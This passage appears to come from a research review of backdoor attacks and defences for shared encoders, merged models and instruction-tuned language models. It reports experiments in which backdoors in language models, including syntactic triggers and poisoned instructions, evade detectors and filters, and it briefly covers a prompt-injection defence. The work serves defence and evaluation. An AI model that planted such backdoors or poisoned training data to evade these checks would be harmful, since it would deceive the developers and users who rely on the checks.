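Feng and colleagues conclude that evading detection while keeping a high success rate is quite difficult. But they didn't test any weights between 0.5 and 1. If both figures change steadily over that range, the patch would reach the 10% threshold while the attack still succeeded about 87% of the time. A lower success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

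### Backdoors planted without a task in mind

Some attackers plant backdoors in a language model without choosing a task, so every later task is hidden at that point. Researchers call these backdoors task-agnostic. The attacker picks a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger and trains the model to give any text that contains it the same feature vector. Attackers usually plant several triggers, each with its own vector, because they can't know which class a later head will assign to each one. Once somebody has built, say, a spam filter on the model, the attacker tries the triggers and keeps one that gets spam through.

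Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, proposed a defence for models that developers leave frozen while training a small set of extra parameters for each task. It has much in common with DECREE:

1. The defender searches for numbers to insert among those that represent the words of a sentence. The inserted numbers should move the model's output far from normal and make the outputs for different sentences nearly identical. Searching over numbers is easier than trying out words.
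2. If the search succeeds, the defender records the resulting features as a sign of a backdoor and searches again for others.
3. While the model is in use, the defender compares each input's features with the recorded ones. If at least about 80% of the features have the same sign, plus or minus, the system treats the input as triggered. It then removes words until the match disappears.

All three steps work on the shared model and do not depend on what the heads do. The search needs about 2,000 ordinary unlabelled sentences.

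Wei and colleagues tested the detector on 480 backdoored and 480 clean models, and it classified 92.8% of them correctly. It missed 40 backdoored models, including 27 versions of RoBERTa-large, one of the two larger models tested. It also raised false alarms on 29 clean models. These figures may slightly overstate the detector's accuracy, because Wei and colleagues tuned it on practice models that they had backdoored with one of the attacks used in the test.

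PICCOLO, a detector that searches for trigger words class by class, found none of the real triggers in 12 backdoored models with a four-class news classifier attached. LMSanitator found at least one of the attacker's planted outputs in every model.

Wei and colleagues also measured how well the full defence protected finished classifiers, in 72 combinations of task, attack and model. The attack success rate fell below 1% in 40 of them and stayed above 15% in five. They gave the defence any planted outputs that its search had missed, which a real defender would not have. In a separate test, the search found 239 of 252 planted outputs, which suggests that this help made little difference.

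As with DECREE, an attacker can weaken detection by making the features of triggered inputs less alike. In the POR attack, a moderate setting cut the detection rate to 50%, while the trigger still caused a wrong answer 78% of the time. Stronger settings cut detection to 3% and then to zero, but the attack's success rate also fell, to 41% and then to 21%. The attacker also lost control over which wrong answer the model gave. At the moderate setting, a trigger produced its expected class only 38% of the time. This would matter to an attacker who needs a particular answer, such as a spammer, but not to one who only wants the system to fail.

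### When the trigger gives itself away

Some defences built for single-task backdoors also work on task-agnostic ones because the triggers are easy to spot. The Onion filter uses a language model to find and remove words that make a text less natural. It doesn't use the classifier, so it can protect a task its designers knew nothing about.

*SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested Onion on existing task-agnostic backdoors. Onion removed almost all the triggers from film reviews and reduced the attacks' success by an average of 70%. Onion's protection was also incomplete in tests by Wei and colleagues. In one test, a simplified version cut an attack's success from 100% to 35.7%, while LMSanitator cut it to 0.6%.

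STRIP, another standard filter, did not work unchanged. It alters each input in many ways and checks how much the classifier's answers vary. An ordinary backdoor forces the same confident answer every time, so STRIP flags inputs with unusually low uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found that a task-agnostic backdoor instead produced unusually high uncertainty. The attacker could not aim the planted features at a particular class, and they ended up near the boundary between classes, where the classifier is unsure.

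Cheng and colleagues therefore reversed the test. Their filter, maxEntropy, rejects inputs whose average uncertainty is too high. They set the limit at 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the classifier assigns two classes equal probability. A classifier that gives one class a probability of 69% and the other 31% is at about that limit. In a test on offensive-language detection, the filter cut the success rate of the POR attack from 100% to 10% without affecting performance on ordinary text.

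This is a large improvement, but it does not show that a filter can protect a task nobody checks. maxEntropy needs the finished classifier's answers, so somebody has to run it separately for each head. Cheng and colleagues also designed the filter with access to triggered examples, which a defender usually lacks.

Neither filter worked well against less visible triggers. Cheng and colleagues went on to propose SynGhost, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, so the text contains no odd word to remove. On film reviews, its triggers still succeeded between 75% and 98.75% of the time after Onion was applied. maxEntropy could not tell triggered text from ordinary text because their uncertainty scores overlapped. Pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary text rarely activates, did not help until it had removed 35% to 45% of them. Onion's earlier success therefore depended on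 the attackers' choice of trigger, which a defender cannot count on.

Cheng and colleagues did not test LMSanitator against the new attack. LMSanitator searches for a short insertion that activates the backdoor, so its search might fail when the trigger is a sentence structure. But its monitor compares features instead of words, so it might still recognise the planted output if the defender could find that output another way.

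### Repairing an encoder without labels

An owner whose encoder is flagged as backdoored may have no clean replacement. Most repair methods need labels, either to reconstruct a trigger for a known class and train the model to ignore it, or to retrain a copy on clean labelled data and use that copy to guide the repair.

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun et al., 2024) found that these methods work poorly on encoders. Training an encoder to ignore the patch that DECREE reconstructs did not fully remove the backdoor. Retraining on a small clean set lowered accuracy and left much of the backdoor in place.

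Han and colleagues' own method, MIMIC, trains a new encoder from random weights, so it does not inherit the backdoor directly. The new encoder learns by imitating the suspect encoder on clean images, which do not contain the trigger. To decide which layers to imitate most closely, Han and colleagues calculate the mutual information between each layer's output and the encoder's final features, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They give more weight to the layers that share more information with the final features, mostly those near the end.

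A theorem partly supports this choice. Each layer works from the output of the one before, so later layers must share at least as much information with the final features as earlier ones do. This holds for any layered network and any images, with or without triggers, so the theorem cannot show that the final layers contain only harmless knowledge. The evidence for that comes from measurements on a backdoored encoder, in which the shared information rose towards the final layers on clean images but stayed negligible on triggered ones.

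Han and colleagues report that MIMIC, using less than 5% of the clean data, significantly reduced the success of two attacks and outperformed seven earlier repair methods. They tested it on three downstream tasks. The repair uses no labels from those tasks, so it could in principle protect a task the owner has not chosen yet. But a new encoder trained on so little data may, like an input cleaner, lose details that an unmonitored head needs.

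Repair has also proved difficult in systems that control movement. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models. A world model turns a camera image into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change after each possible action. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose an action. The attacker controls only the published world model, while the victim chooses the goal and trains or runs the controller with clean data.

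In the strongest settings, the trigger made the controller take the attacker's chosen action at every step. The attacker did not need to know the victim's goal, but had to design the backdoor for a particular kind of controller. Success on ordinary tasks stayed at roughly 75% or above, and a victim without a clean model for comparison might well accept that rate. Prediction errors and other checks on clean data did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

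Moderate retraining on clean data kept the model useful but left the triggered failure in place. Aggressive retraining could remove the failure, but only after ordinary control had become much worse. The other repairs that Riaño and colleagues tried made it harder for the attacker to choose the action, but the trigger still stopped the controller from performing its task. A detector could recognise the trigger while the system was running, but detection does not determine what the controller should do instead. The gate could send a flagged visitor to a guard, whereas a moving robot may have no safe way to pause.

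### When the backdoor resembles the main task

How easy a backdoor is to detect also depends on what it does. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, treat the backdoor as a task of its own and measure how far it is from the model's main task. They describe a task by how often each pair of input *x* and answer *y* occurs. The distance between the main task *P* and the backdoor task *Q* is

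*d*(*P*, *Q*) = largest possible value of [average of *h*(*x*, *y*) under *P* − average of *h*(*x*, *y*) under *Q*]

where *h* can be any rule that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. If no rule can tell the tasks apart, the distance is 0. If some rule separates them perfectly, it is 1.

In tests with six detectors and four image datasets, Tang and colleagues found that the smaller this distance, the harder the backdoor was to detect. Most existing attacks reduced the distance only slightly, because they did not make both the triggered inputs and the resulting answers resemble those of the main task. An attack designed to keep the distance below a chosen limit evaded detection better.

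The defenders in this study knew the main task, but the definition can also be applied to defenders who see only some of the answers. Suppose a backdoor at the gate changes only the age estimate, and its trigger is an ordinary pair of glasses. Visitors wear those glasses in 4% of the main task's photographs and 10% of the backdoor task's. A defender who sees the age estimates can use a rule that picks out photographs with both the glasses and a wrong age. These make up 10% of the backdoor task and none of the main task, so the distance is 0.10. A defender who sees only identities can compare only how often the glasses appear, which gives a distance of 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. If the glasses were equally common in both tasks, this second distance would be zero.

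Hiding an answer cannot increase the distance, because a defender who sees the answer can still use any rule that ignores it. By this measure, a backdoor confined to an unmonitored task is at least as hard to detect as one whose effects the defender can see.

Inspecting the encoder might not solve this. DECREE and LMSanitator look for a trigger that gives different inputs nearly the same features. A backdoor that changed only the features the age head relies on would leave visitors' other features as varied as before, so neither detector would have its usual signal. The theoretical results on undetectable backdoors are another reason not to rely on any single inspection. No published experiment seems to have tested either detector against a backdoor that leaves the visible tasks unaffected in this way.

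## Experiments: backdoors that reach another party's task

With model merging, an attacker can reach other people's tasks by contributing just one of the models that somebody else combines, without publishing the encoder that everybody starts from. The same attacker can target either the task they contributed or another contributor's task, so the two attacks can be compared.

### Adding models together

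Several developers download the same public model, and each trains a copy for one task. Subtracting the public model's weights from a copy's weights gives that task's vector, Δ. Anyone who wants a single model for all the tasks can then add the vectors to the public model:

θ_merged = θ_public + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ

Each λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a vector to add. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the public model, 0.62 in a model for cars and 0.46 in a model for everyday objects. If both λs are 0.3, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.524.

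Merging methods differ mainly in how they choose the λs. Simple averaging divides by the number of models, and task arithmetic uses one fixed value. Ties removes small and conflicting changes before adding the rest. RegMean is designed to keep each layer's outputs close to those of the original models. AdaMerging uses unlabelled images to tune a separate λ for every layer, and Surgery adds a small correction module to the merged model.

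Merging shrinks the attacker's weight change, including the backdoor in it. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues tried older attacks on a model for CIFAR-100, then merged it with five clean models. The patch attack from 2017 worked 100% of the time before merging and 4.99% of the time after merging with task arithmetic. A stronger attack, Dynamic Backdoor, still worked 20.88% of the time on CIFAR-100 after merging, but only 1.95% of the time when the attacker aimed at another contributor's task, classifying cars. Merging therefore acts as an accidental defence, and against Dynamic Backdoor it protected the other contributor's task better than the attacker's own.

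### The same kind of attack on two tasks

Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack to survive merging. Its trigger already pushes the public model towards the attacker's class, and the contributed model responds to that trigger even when λ is small. They call the attack on-task if it targets the contributed task and off-task if it targets another party's task. In the main on-task test, the attack aims to have triggered CIFAR-100 images classified as "aquarium fish". The main off-task test is the earlier example, in which it aims to have triggered cars classified as "Acura RL".

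This attack assumes that the attacker can retrain the whole model. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who only have the resources for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights. With LoRA, BadMerging's success rate fell to 57.33% on-task and 35.30% off-task in one test. LoBAM's method restores the success rate by amplifying the part of the weight change that carries the backdoor.

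Each cell below gives the on-task success rate, then the off-task success rate. The BadMerging figures are for an attacker who contributed a CIFAR-100 model. The LoBAM figures are averages over three sets of tasks, calculated from the published results for the larger model.

| Merging method | BadMerging, smaller model | BadMerging, larger model | LoBAM, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | not tested | not tested | 98.1% / 97.7% |
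| Task arithmetic | 98.14% / 96.28% | 94.53% / 88.35% | 99.1% / 98.7% |
| Ties | 99.26% / 90.26% | 99.97% / 86.9% | 98.8% / 98.2% |
| RegMean | 96.71% / 89.21% | 98.18% / 78.97% | not tested |
| AdaMerging | 99.48% / 95.03% | 99.21% / 88.21% | 78.0% / 78.9% |
| Surgery | 99.15% / 90.75% | 98.06% / 80.7% | not tested |

BadMerging was weaker off-task than on-task in every case, by 2 to 9 percentage points on the smaller model and 6 to 19 on the larger one. The true difference may be greater, because the off-task trigger covered 1.5% of the image and the on-task trigger only 1%. LoBAM shows almost no difference between the two.

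Off-task success also depended on the target. With task arithmetic on the smaller model, it was 86.82% for another type of Acura and 99.98% for an aeroplane cabin, a class in a collection of scenes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cars are harder targets because many car classes resemble one another.

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker did not know the other contributors' models. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker those models' weight changes, off-task success rose only from 96.28% to 97.93%. The attacker also did not need to know the other classes in the task. With the same contributed model, the attack succeeded between 95.77% and 97.55% of the time on four new tasks that included the Acura among unrelated classes. The merged model's average accuracy on ordinary images was 76.55% with the backdoor and 76.51% without it, so checking accuracy would not have revealed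 the attack.

### A weakness in the public model

Part of this success does not depend on the attacker's model. When Zhang and colleagues left that model out of the merge, the off-task trigger still produced the attacker's class 61.08% of the time with task arithmetic and 48.76% with AdaMerging.

In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure, with the BadMerging trigger fooling a clean, unmerged car model 79.31% of the time. In these cases, the trigger is an adversarial example confined to a small patch. It exploits a weakness that the car model inherited from the public model, and the malicious contribution makes that weakness worse.

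Even a perfect detector that rejected the attacker's model would therefore leave much of the problem in place. On the larger model, however, the trigger fooled the clean car model only 0.38% of the time but the merged model 85.01% of the time, so nearly all of the effect came from the backdoor.

### What the existing defences did

Zhang and colleagues tested a repair method, a filter for incoming images, and two detectors, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD. MM-BD looks for a class that the model can score above the others by an unusually large margin. The filter, Scale-up, alters each image and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

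In the table, the first figure in each pair is for an attacker who contributed a CIFAR-100 model and the second is for one who contributed a model for 100 ImageNet classes.

| Defence | What counts as detection | On-task attack | Off-task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse on the merged model | Index above 2 | 1.31, 0.94 | 0.89, 1.78 |
| Neural Cleanse on the contributed model | Index above 2 | 1.01, 1.57 | 1.51, 0.98 |
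| MM-BD on the merged model | p-value below 0.05 | 0.34, 0.49 | 0.71, 0.42 |
| MM-BD on the contributed model | p-value below 0.05 | 0.68, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.70 |
| Scale-up on the merged model | Share of triggered images caught | 63%, 39% | 51%, 73% |

The two detectors missed every backdoor. Scale-up caught more than half of the triggered images on average, but only with a threshold that also rejected 10% of ordinary images. It did better on-task in one case and off-task in the other, so it showed no clear advantage on either.

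When Zhang and colleagues applied fine-pruning, the repair method, to the contributed model, its accuracy fell below 50%, but the success rate of on-task attacks fell by only 0.5 to 1 percentage points. When they pruned the merged model instead, the success rate fell by about 11 points in one case and 0.7 in the other. They report a similar loss of accuracy for off-task attacks, but no success rates.

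Neural Cleanse did no better against LoBAM. Yin and colleagues measured indices of 1.04 to 1.57 for on-task attacks and 0.83 to 1.46 for off-task attacks, all below its detection threshold. Scale-up's scores were also below its threshold in all six cases.

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the task under attack, which gave the defender an advantage. For the off-task attack, this meant searching the car classes. Unlike in the encoder experiment of Feng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse failed even on the right task, so the tests could not show whether its protection spreads to other tasks.

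### Subtracting a backdoor

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor vector as the difference between a backdoored model's weights and those of a clean model trained for the same task. Adding more of this vector strengthens the attack and subtracting it weakens the attack, so subtraction might remove a backdoor that merging added. A defender does not have the attacker's vector, but may be able to make a substitute.

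Their defence, called injection backdoor vector subtraction (IBVS), uses a backdoor that the defender plants deliberately. The defender trains one model to respond to a plain white square and another without it, then subtracts the difference from the merged model:

θ_repaired = θ_merged − λ(θ_square − θ_clean)

The defender can use any dataset and does not need the attacker's trigger, class or data.

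The defence relies on different backdoors changing the weights in similar ways. Pawlak and colleagues found some evidence for this. Adding one backdoor vector often strengthened another attack, even when the triggers were in different places. But the effect was weaker when the backdoors had different target classes or came from different tasks, so the defence may work less well when the defender doesn't know the attacker's target class or task. They also focused on merging several models for the same task, and measured success on the attacker's own task.

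Zhu and colleagues retested IBVS off-task, with CIFAR-100 as the contributed task and cars as the target. It reduced BadMerging's success rate from 98.42% to 64.18%, but average accuracy on the six merged tasks fell from 63.62% to 42.85%. IBVS worked much better against LoBAM, reducing its success rate from 86.12% to 8.56%, but accuracy again fell by about 20 points.

### Training a correction instead

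Zhu and colleagues argue that subtraction is too crude because the same weights carry both the backdoor and ordinary skills. Their defence, linear feature path minimization (LFPM), trains a correction and merges it into the model as though it were another task. The defender needs the public model, the merged model and 10,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, but no data from the target task.

1. The defender finds 16 directions in the merged model's features that contribute little to classifying the photographs correctly. The defender then learns a disturbance that moves the features strongly in those directions and leaves the others much as they were. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
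2. The defender trains a copy of the public model to classify the photographs correctly with and without the disturbance. The training also mixes this copy's features with the merged model's and requires the mixture to give the right answers.
3. The defender combines the two models:

θ_repaired = θ_public + (1 − α)Δ_merged + αΔ_correction

In the first step, the defender looks for shifts that leave the known answers unchanged, so that it can train against them. This search uses the same geometry that lets an attack leave the visible tasks unaffected.

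The third step assumes that mixing two models' weights has roughly the same effect as mixing their features. Zhu and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is at most

½ × α(1 − α) × (greatest curvature) × (distance between the models)²

Curvature measures how far the output departs from a straight line as the weights change. For a given pair of models, the bound is largest at α = 0.5 and shrinks towards either end of α's range. In the paper's measurements, the assumption held for the trained correction only when α was between about 0.6 and 1. The tests against BadMerging nevertheless used α = 0.5, so the theory does not fully explain their result.

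The experiments compared LFPM with IBVS and three other defences, SAU, SAM and PAM. SAU retrains the model on adversarial examples chosen to expose backdoors. SAM and PAM search for weights that can change slightly without affecting performance, and in these experiments both were trained on the same disturbed images as LFPM. All the attacks below are off-task, with cars as the target.

| Defence | BadMerging success | Average accuracy after that defence | Success of a strengthened BadMerging | LoBAM success | BadMerging success, larger model |
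|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42% | 63.62% | 99.96% | 86.12% | 85.01% |
| IBVS | 64.18% | 42.85% | 80.06% | 8.56% | 90.26% |
| SAU | 63.00% | 47.00% | 99.20% | 7.30% | 3.25% |
| SAM | 10.03% | 40.55% | 32.30% | 3.18% | 1.72% |
| PAM | 4.42% | 46.72% | 18.14% | 3.07% | 23.57% |
| LFPM | 0.49% | 58.67% | 2.38% | 3.84% | 0.89% |

LFPM reduced the attack's success rate far below the trigger's 79.31% on a clean car model, so it must have corrected the planted backdoor and much of the weakness inherited from the public model. It also worked when two contributors attacked different tasks at once.

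The correction helped with tasks that the attacker had not targeted. Adding the car trigger to images from the other five tasks changed the undefended model's answer 69.64% of the time on average. After LFPM this fell to 11.7%. (The published average of 9.85% for LFPM includes the car task, unlike the averages for the other defences.)

This is the most encouraging result for a defender who does not know which task a merging attack targets, but some tasks lost much more accuracy than others. Accuracy fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on traffic signs, while the other four tasks lost less than three points each. One possible reason is that the satellite and traffic-sign tasks need some of the features that are unimportant for ImageNet photographs. Another is that α = 0.5 halves every original task vector. An owner who checked only the pet classifier, which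 lost 0.33 points, would have missed the larger losses.

The defender also has to choose α. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.5 for BadMerging and 0.8 for LoBAM, but a defender who doesn't know the attack may struggle to choose the right value. Their strengthened attack is designed to make the backdoor's features more like ordinary ones, which should make them harder to separate. They describe it as a general test, not one specific to LFPM, so an attacker who optimised against the complete defence might do better.

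In every set of tasks that Zhu and colleagues used, the attacker targeted another contributor's task, whereas Pawlak and colleagues measured success on the contributed task. A controlled comparison would take a defence that works against these attacks and test it on matched on-task and off-task versions of them. No published experiment seems to have done this.

### Diluting the backdoor

A simpler defence is to merge in more clean models to shrink the malicious one's share of the result. This did little against BadMerging. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of merged tasks from two to eight, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 92.52% on-task and from 97.22% to 93.78% off-task.

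*BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested dilution against a different backdoor, one meant to work whether users add a task vector to a model or subtract it to make the model forget a task. Its co-authors include Zhe, who led the 2024 hidden-task experiment. Combining the backdoored vector with seven clean tasks sharply reduced the backdoor's success in most settings. But merging more than four clean tasks at a high λ badly damaged accuracy even without an attack, and at a lower λ the backdoor could remain effective.

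Hsu and colleagues also tried the defence DAM, which is designed for merged models and searches for weights to mask. It could weaken the backdoor, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 1%. IBVS worked against only a few kinds of attack and did not stop BadTV.

### Poisoning one task through another

Harm can also cross from one task to another when a single developer trains all the tasks together. Zhao, An and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*. In this older kind of multi-task model, each task has its own list of weights, *w*ᵢ, and the model learns how the tasks are related. Training minimises

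total error on all tasks + λ₁‖*W*‖² + λ₂ tr(*W*Ω⁻¹*W*ᵀ)

*W* contains all the tasks' weights, and Ω is a table of how strongly each pair of tasks is related. The last term pulls the weights of closely related tasks together. This helps a task with little data, but it also lets bad data for one task affect another.

Take two tasks with one weight each, and suppose clean data would set both weights to 1. An attacker then poisons the first task so that its data favour a weight of 3. A simplified version of the training would minimise

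(*w*₁ − 3)² + (*w*₂ − 1)² + (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²

The solution is *w*₁ = 2.33 and *w*₂ = 1.67. The second task's weight has risen by two thirds, although nobody changed its data. Without the last term, it would have stayed at 1.

Zhao and colleagues let the attacker choose any set of tasks to poison and any set of target tasks to damage. The attacker looks for data to add that will maximise the error on the target tasks after the victim trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The attack is direct if the two sets are the same and indirect if they differ.

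On real datasets, both direct and indirect attacks significantly reduced performance on the target tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the tasks involved were always strongly correlated, and suggest that this could help defenders. A defender could, for example, inspect the data for every task closely related to an important one. These tasks are fairly easy to identify because the model records the relationships between tasks in Ω. The gate's backbone has no such record, so its owner would have to estimate which visible tasks could harm the age estimate.

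### Poisoned instructions and tasks absent from the poison

Language models make it harder to list the tasks at risk. Developers train them on examples of many tasks, each with a written instruction, so that the models can follow instructions for tasks they have not seen. A backdoor can also generalise to tasks that were not in the training data.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that a backdoor can affect held-out tasks, which appear in neither the poisoned examples nor the rest of the training data. The attacker contributes examples that associate a chosen phrase, such as a person's name, with a particular kind of output. As few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat the phrase as negative or produce useless output when the phrase appeared. Larger models were more vulnerable.

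The experiments tested two kinds of defence. One filters the training data by removing examples on which the model has an unusually high error, since a poisoned example often has the wrong answer. The other limits how thoroughly the model can learn the poison, for instance by training for less time. Both gave moderate protection and reduced ordinary accuracy. A defender can use the filter without knowing which later task the attacker will exploit, because it removes the poison before training. But it has to remove enough of the poison, and a poisoned example with a plausible answer is harder to detect.

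In *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023), Xu, Ma and colleagues poisoned the instructions instead of the examples. Their backdoors transferred to 15 other datasets without further poisoning. They found that training on human feedback and showing the model clean examples could reduce the effect somewhat. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) concludes more generally that defences that work only on the training data are not enough against sophisticated poisoning attacks.

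### An extra task that the owner did not ask for

In model hijacking, the attacker instead wants the model to perform an extra task well, while the owner checks only the original one. The model answers the extra task using the original task's labels, which the attacker translates back into the extra task's labels. The extra task therefore cannot have more classes than the original.

Hsu and colleagues tested hijacking through task vectors. In one case, a model for classifying land use in satellite images kept 94.46% accuracy on that task and also read house numbers with 97.19% accuracy. An owner who tested it only on satellite images would have found that it worked well.

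Adding a clean task did not remove the hijacked task, which still worked more than 80% of the time when its vector was merged with a clean CIFAR-100 vector and a separate backdoored one. The sharp drop with seven clean tasks was for backdoors, so it does not show whether adding that many would remove a hijacked task.

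## How defences are tested now, and what test would settle the question

Researchers have tried defences on new datasets, on tasks added later and on other people's tasks. But no one seems to have published an experiment that attacks a task the defence was not built to cover, then compares the result with a defence that did cover it. Part of the reason, according to reviews of the field, is that most tests check only whether a defence works on the task it was designed for, and many do not check even that very strictly.

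### What 183 papers tested

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers test backdoor defences. They read 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences, and recorded each paper's datasets, models, attacks, measures and assumptions.

Most of the papers test a defence on about three datasets and one to three types of model, against one to five attacks. Over 73% use the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% use the full ImageNet. The two most common attacks are the original patch attack and one that blends a faint second image into the photograph. Both date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021.

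The table shows how many papers report each kind of result.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | About 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| A test that considers an adaptive attacker | About 58% overall |
| Running time | About 5% overall |
| How stealthy the attack is | 9 of 183 papers |

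(The introduction to the review says that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 58%.)

Abad and colleagues define stealthiness as how hard it is to notice an attack in the image, the features or the weights. A backdoor confined to an unmonitored task would be stealthy in another way, because nobody looks at the answers it changes. The review has no category for this and did not record whether papers tested an unmonitored task, so it cannot establish that none of the 183 did. The list includes DECREE and LMSanitator, neither of which seems to have been tested against a backdoor that leaves the visible tasks unaffected. It also includes a few papers whose titles mention backdoored encoders or merged models.

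Abad and colleagues also ran 15 of the defences themselves, with the default settings from each defence's published code. Performance on one dataset was a poor guide to performance on another. On ImageNet, a defence called Metasift kept the average attack success rate below 2% and accuracy at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced average accuracy to between 9% and 13%. These were separate models with one task each, and the defender could measure the damage. Default settings could also fail on a hidden task, where nobody would be checking accuracy.

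A low attack success rate can also mean that the defence has broken the model. On ImageNet, the defence I-BAU kept the average attack success rate below 5%, but the defended models classified only 1% to 2% of ordinary images correctly. Some defences also reduced accuracy when there was no backdoor to remove. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU cut the average accuracy of such models from about 80% to 39.6%.

### Tests on other tasks usually involve other models

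Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed image models more broadly in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* and also found that researchers had not tested many defences well enough against adaptive attackers. They recommend benchmarks that cover classifying images, detecting objects and labelling every pixel. Such benchmarks would show whether a defence designed for classifiers can be adapted to detectors, but not whether protecting one output of a model also protects another output that the defender ignored.

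*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test. TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme in which several teams built backdoor detectors. NIST tested the detectors on data it had withheld from the teams, so that they could not tune their methods to the test. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took significant work. A hidden-task test could also withhold data, but it would need to withhold a whole task, including its labels and head.

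A recent experiment on AI agents comes closer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains a defence called RETA on one set of agent tasks, then tests it on two other sets without retraining. RETA lowered the attack success rate from 58.6% without a defence to 9.1% on one of these sets, and from 55.4% to 0.1% on the other.

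This shows the defence helps on tasks it was not trained on. But the comparison does not include a version of RETA trained on the two new sets, so it cannot show how much protection RETA lost by leaving them out. The attacks in this comparison were also static.

### How strong should the attack be?

A weak attack makes any defence look good, on both hidden and visible tasks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect, and attributes this largely to the difficulty of testing security.

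*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has fully specified the defence. Only the agreed threat model, such as the budget ε, limits the attacker. If the defender later changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again.

The same paper recommends running several attacks and counting the most harmful result for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images. Averaging their results gives a robust accuracy of 50%. But if the two sets of 50 don't overlap, an attacker who can use either attack will always succeed, so the true robust accuracy is zero.

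An adaptive test is weak evidence for a defence if the attack is poorly designed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. The 58% in the review of backdoor defences therefore probably overstates the share of papers with a convincing adaptive test.

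An adaptive attack can succeed much more often than static ones. In the RETA experiment, static attacks succeeded 4.19% of the time against a model trained only on examples of attacks, while an adaptive attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. With the full method, the figures were 2.9% and 7.5%.

### Why incident reports cannot settle the question

A real attack on an undisclosed task would at least show that the threat is practical. There seems to be no well-documented public case, but even if a thorough search of public AI incident databases found none, that would prove little.

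*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. An attack on the gate's age estimate could fail at any of them:

- **Detection:** somebody has to notice that the ages are wrong.
- **Attribution:** they have to recognise a failure of the AI system. A few wrong ages may look like ordinary mistakes by the visitors or the staff.
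- **Recording:** somebody has to keep a record of what happened.
- **Disclosure:** the owner, or someone else who knows, has to report it. The owner would have to admit to estimating visitors' ages without telling them.
- **Capture:** the database has to pick up the report.
- **Scope:** the incident has to fit the database's definition. A visitor who only protected their own privacy may not have caused a harm that counts.

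The losses multiply. If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would reach the database.

The databases also have gaps. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that few cover AI security and that most rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases that rely on the media miss unreported incidents and give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the best known.

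Even a reported case might be hard to interpret. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty, including about causes and technical details, is unavoidable. Readers of a news story about wrong ages might not be able to tell whether somebody had altered the photographs.

If a search found no incidents, that would therefore be weak evidence that no such attack has yet caused obvious, newsworthy harm, but it would not show that such attacks are rare. It would also be almost no evidence of how well defences work, because an attack that a defence blocked would usually leave no incident to report.

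### Three models and two attackers

A controlled experiment could answer the question directly. CelebA, the face dataset that Zhe and colleagues used, is a convenient place to start because it labels each photograph for 40 yes-or-no attributes, and a tester can treat any one of them as the hidden task.

For each hidden task, the tester needs three models with the same architecture and training data:

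1. An undefended model, which learns every task from ordinary photographs.
2. A model whose defence ignores the hidden task. It still learns that task from ordinary photographs, but the practice attacks do not target it and the model never learns its correct answers on altered photographs. In the notation used for multi-task training, *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are both zero.
3. A model whose defence covers every task, including the hidden one.

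The third model shows how much the defence could have protected this task. Without it, a poor result could mean either that protection does not spread to hidden tasks or that this task is hard to protect.

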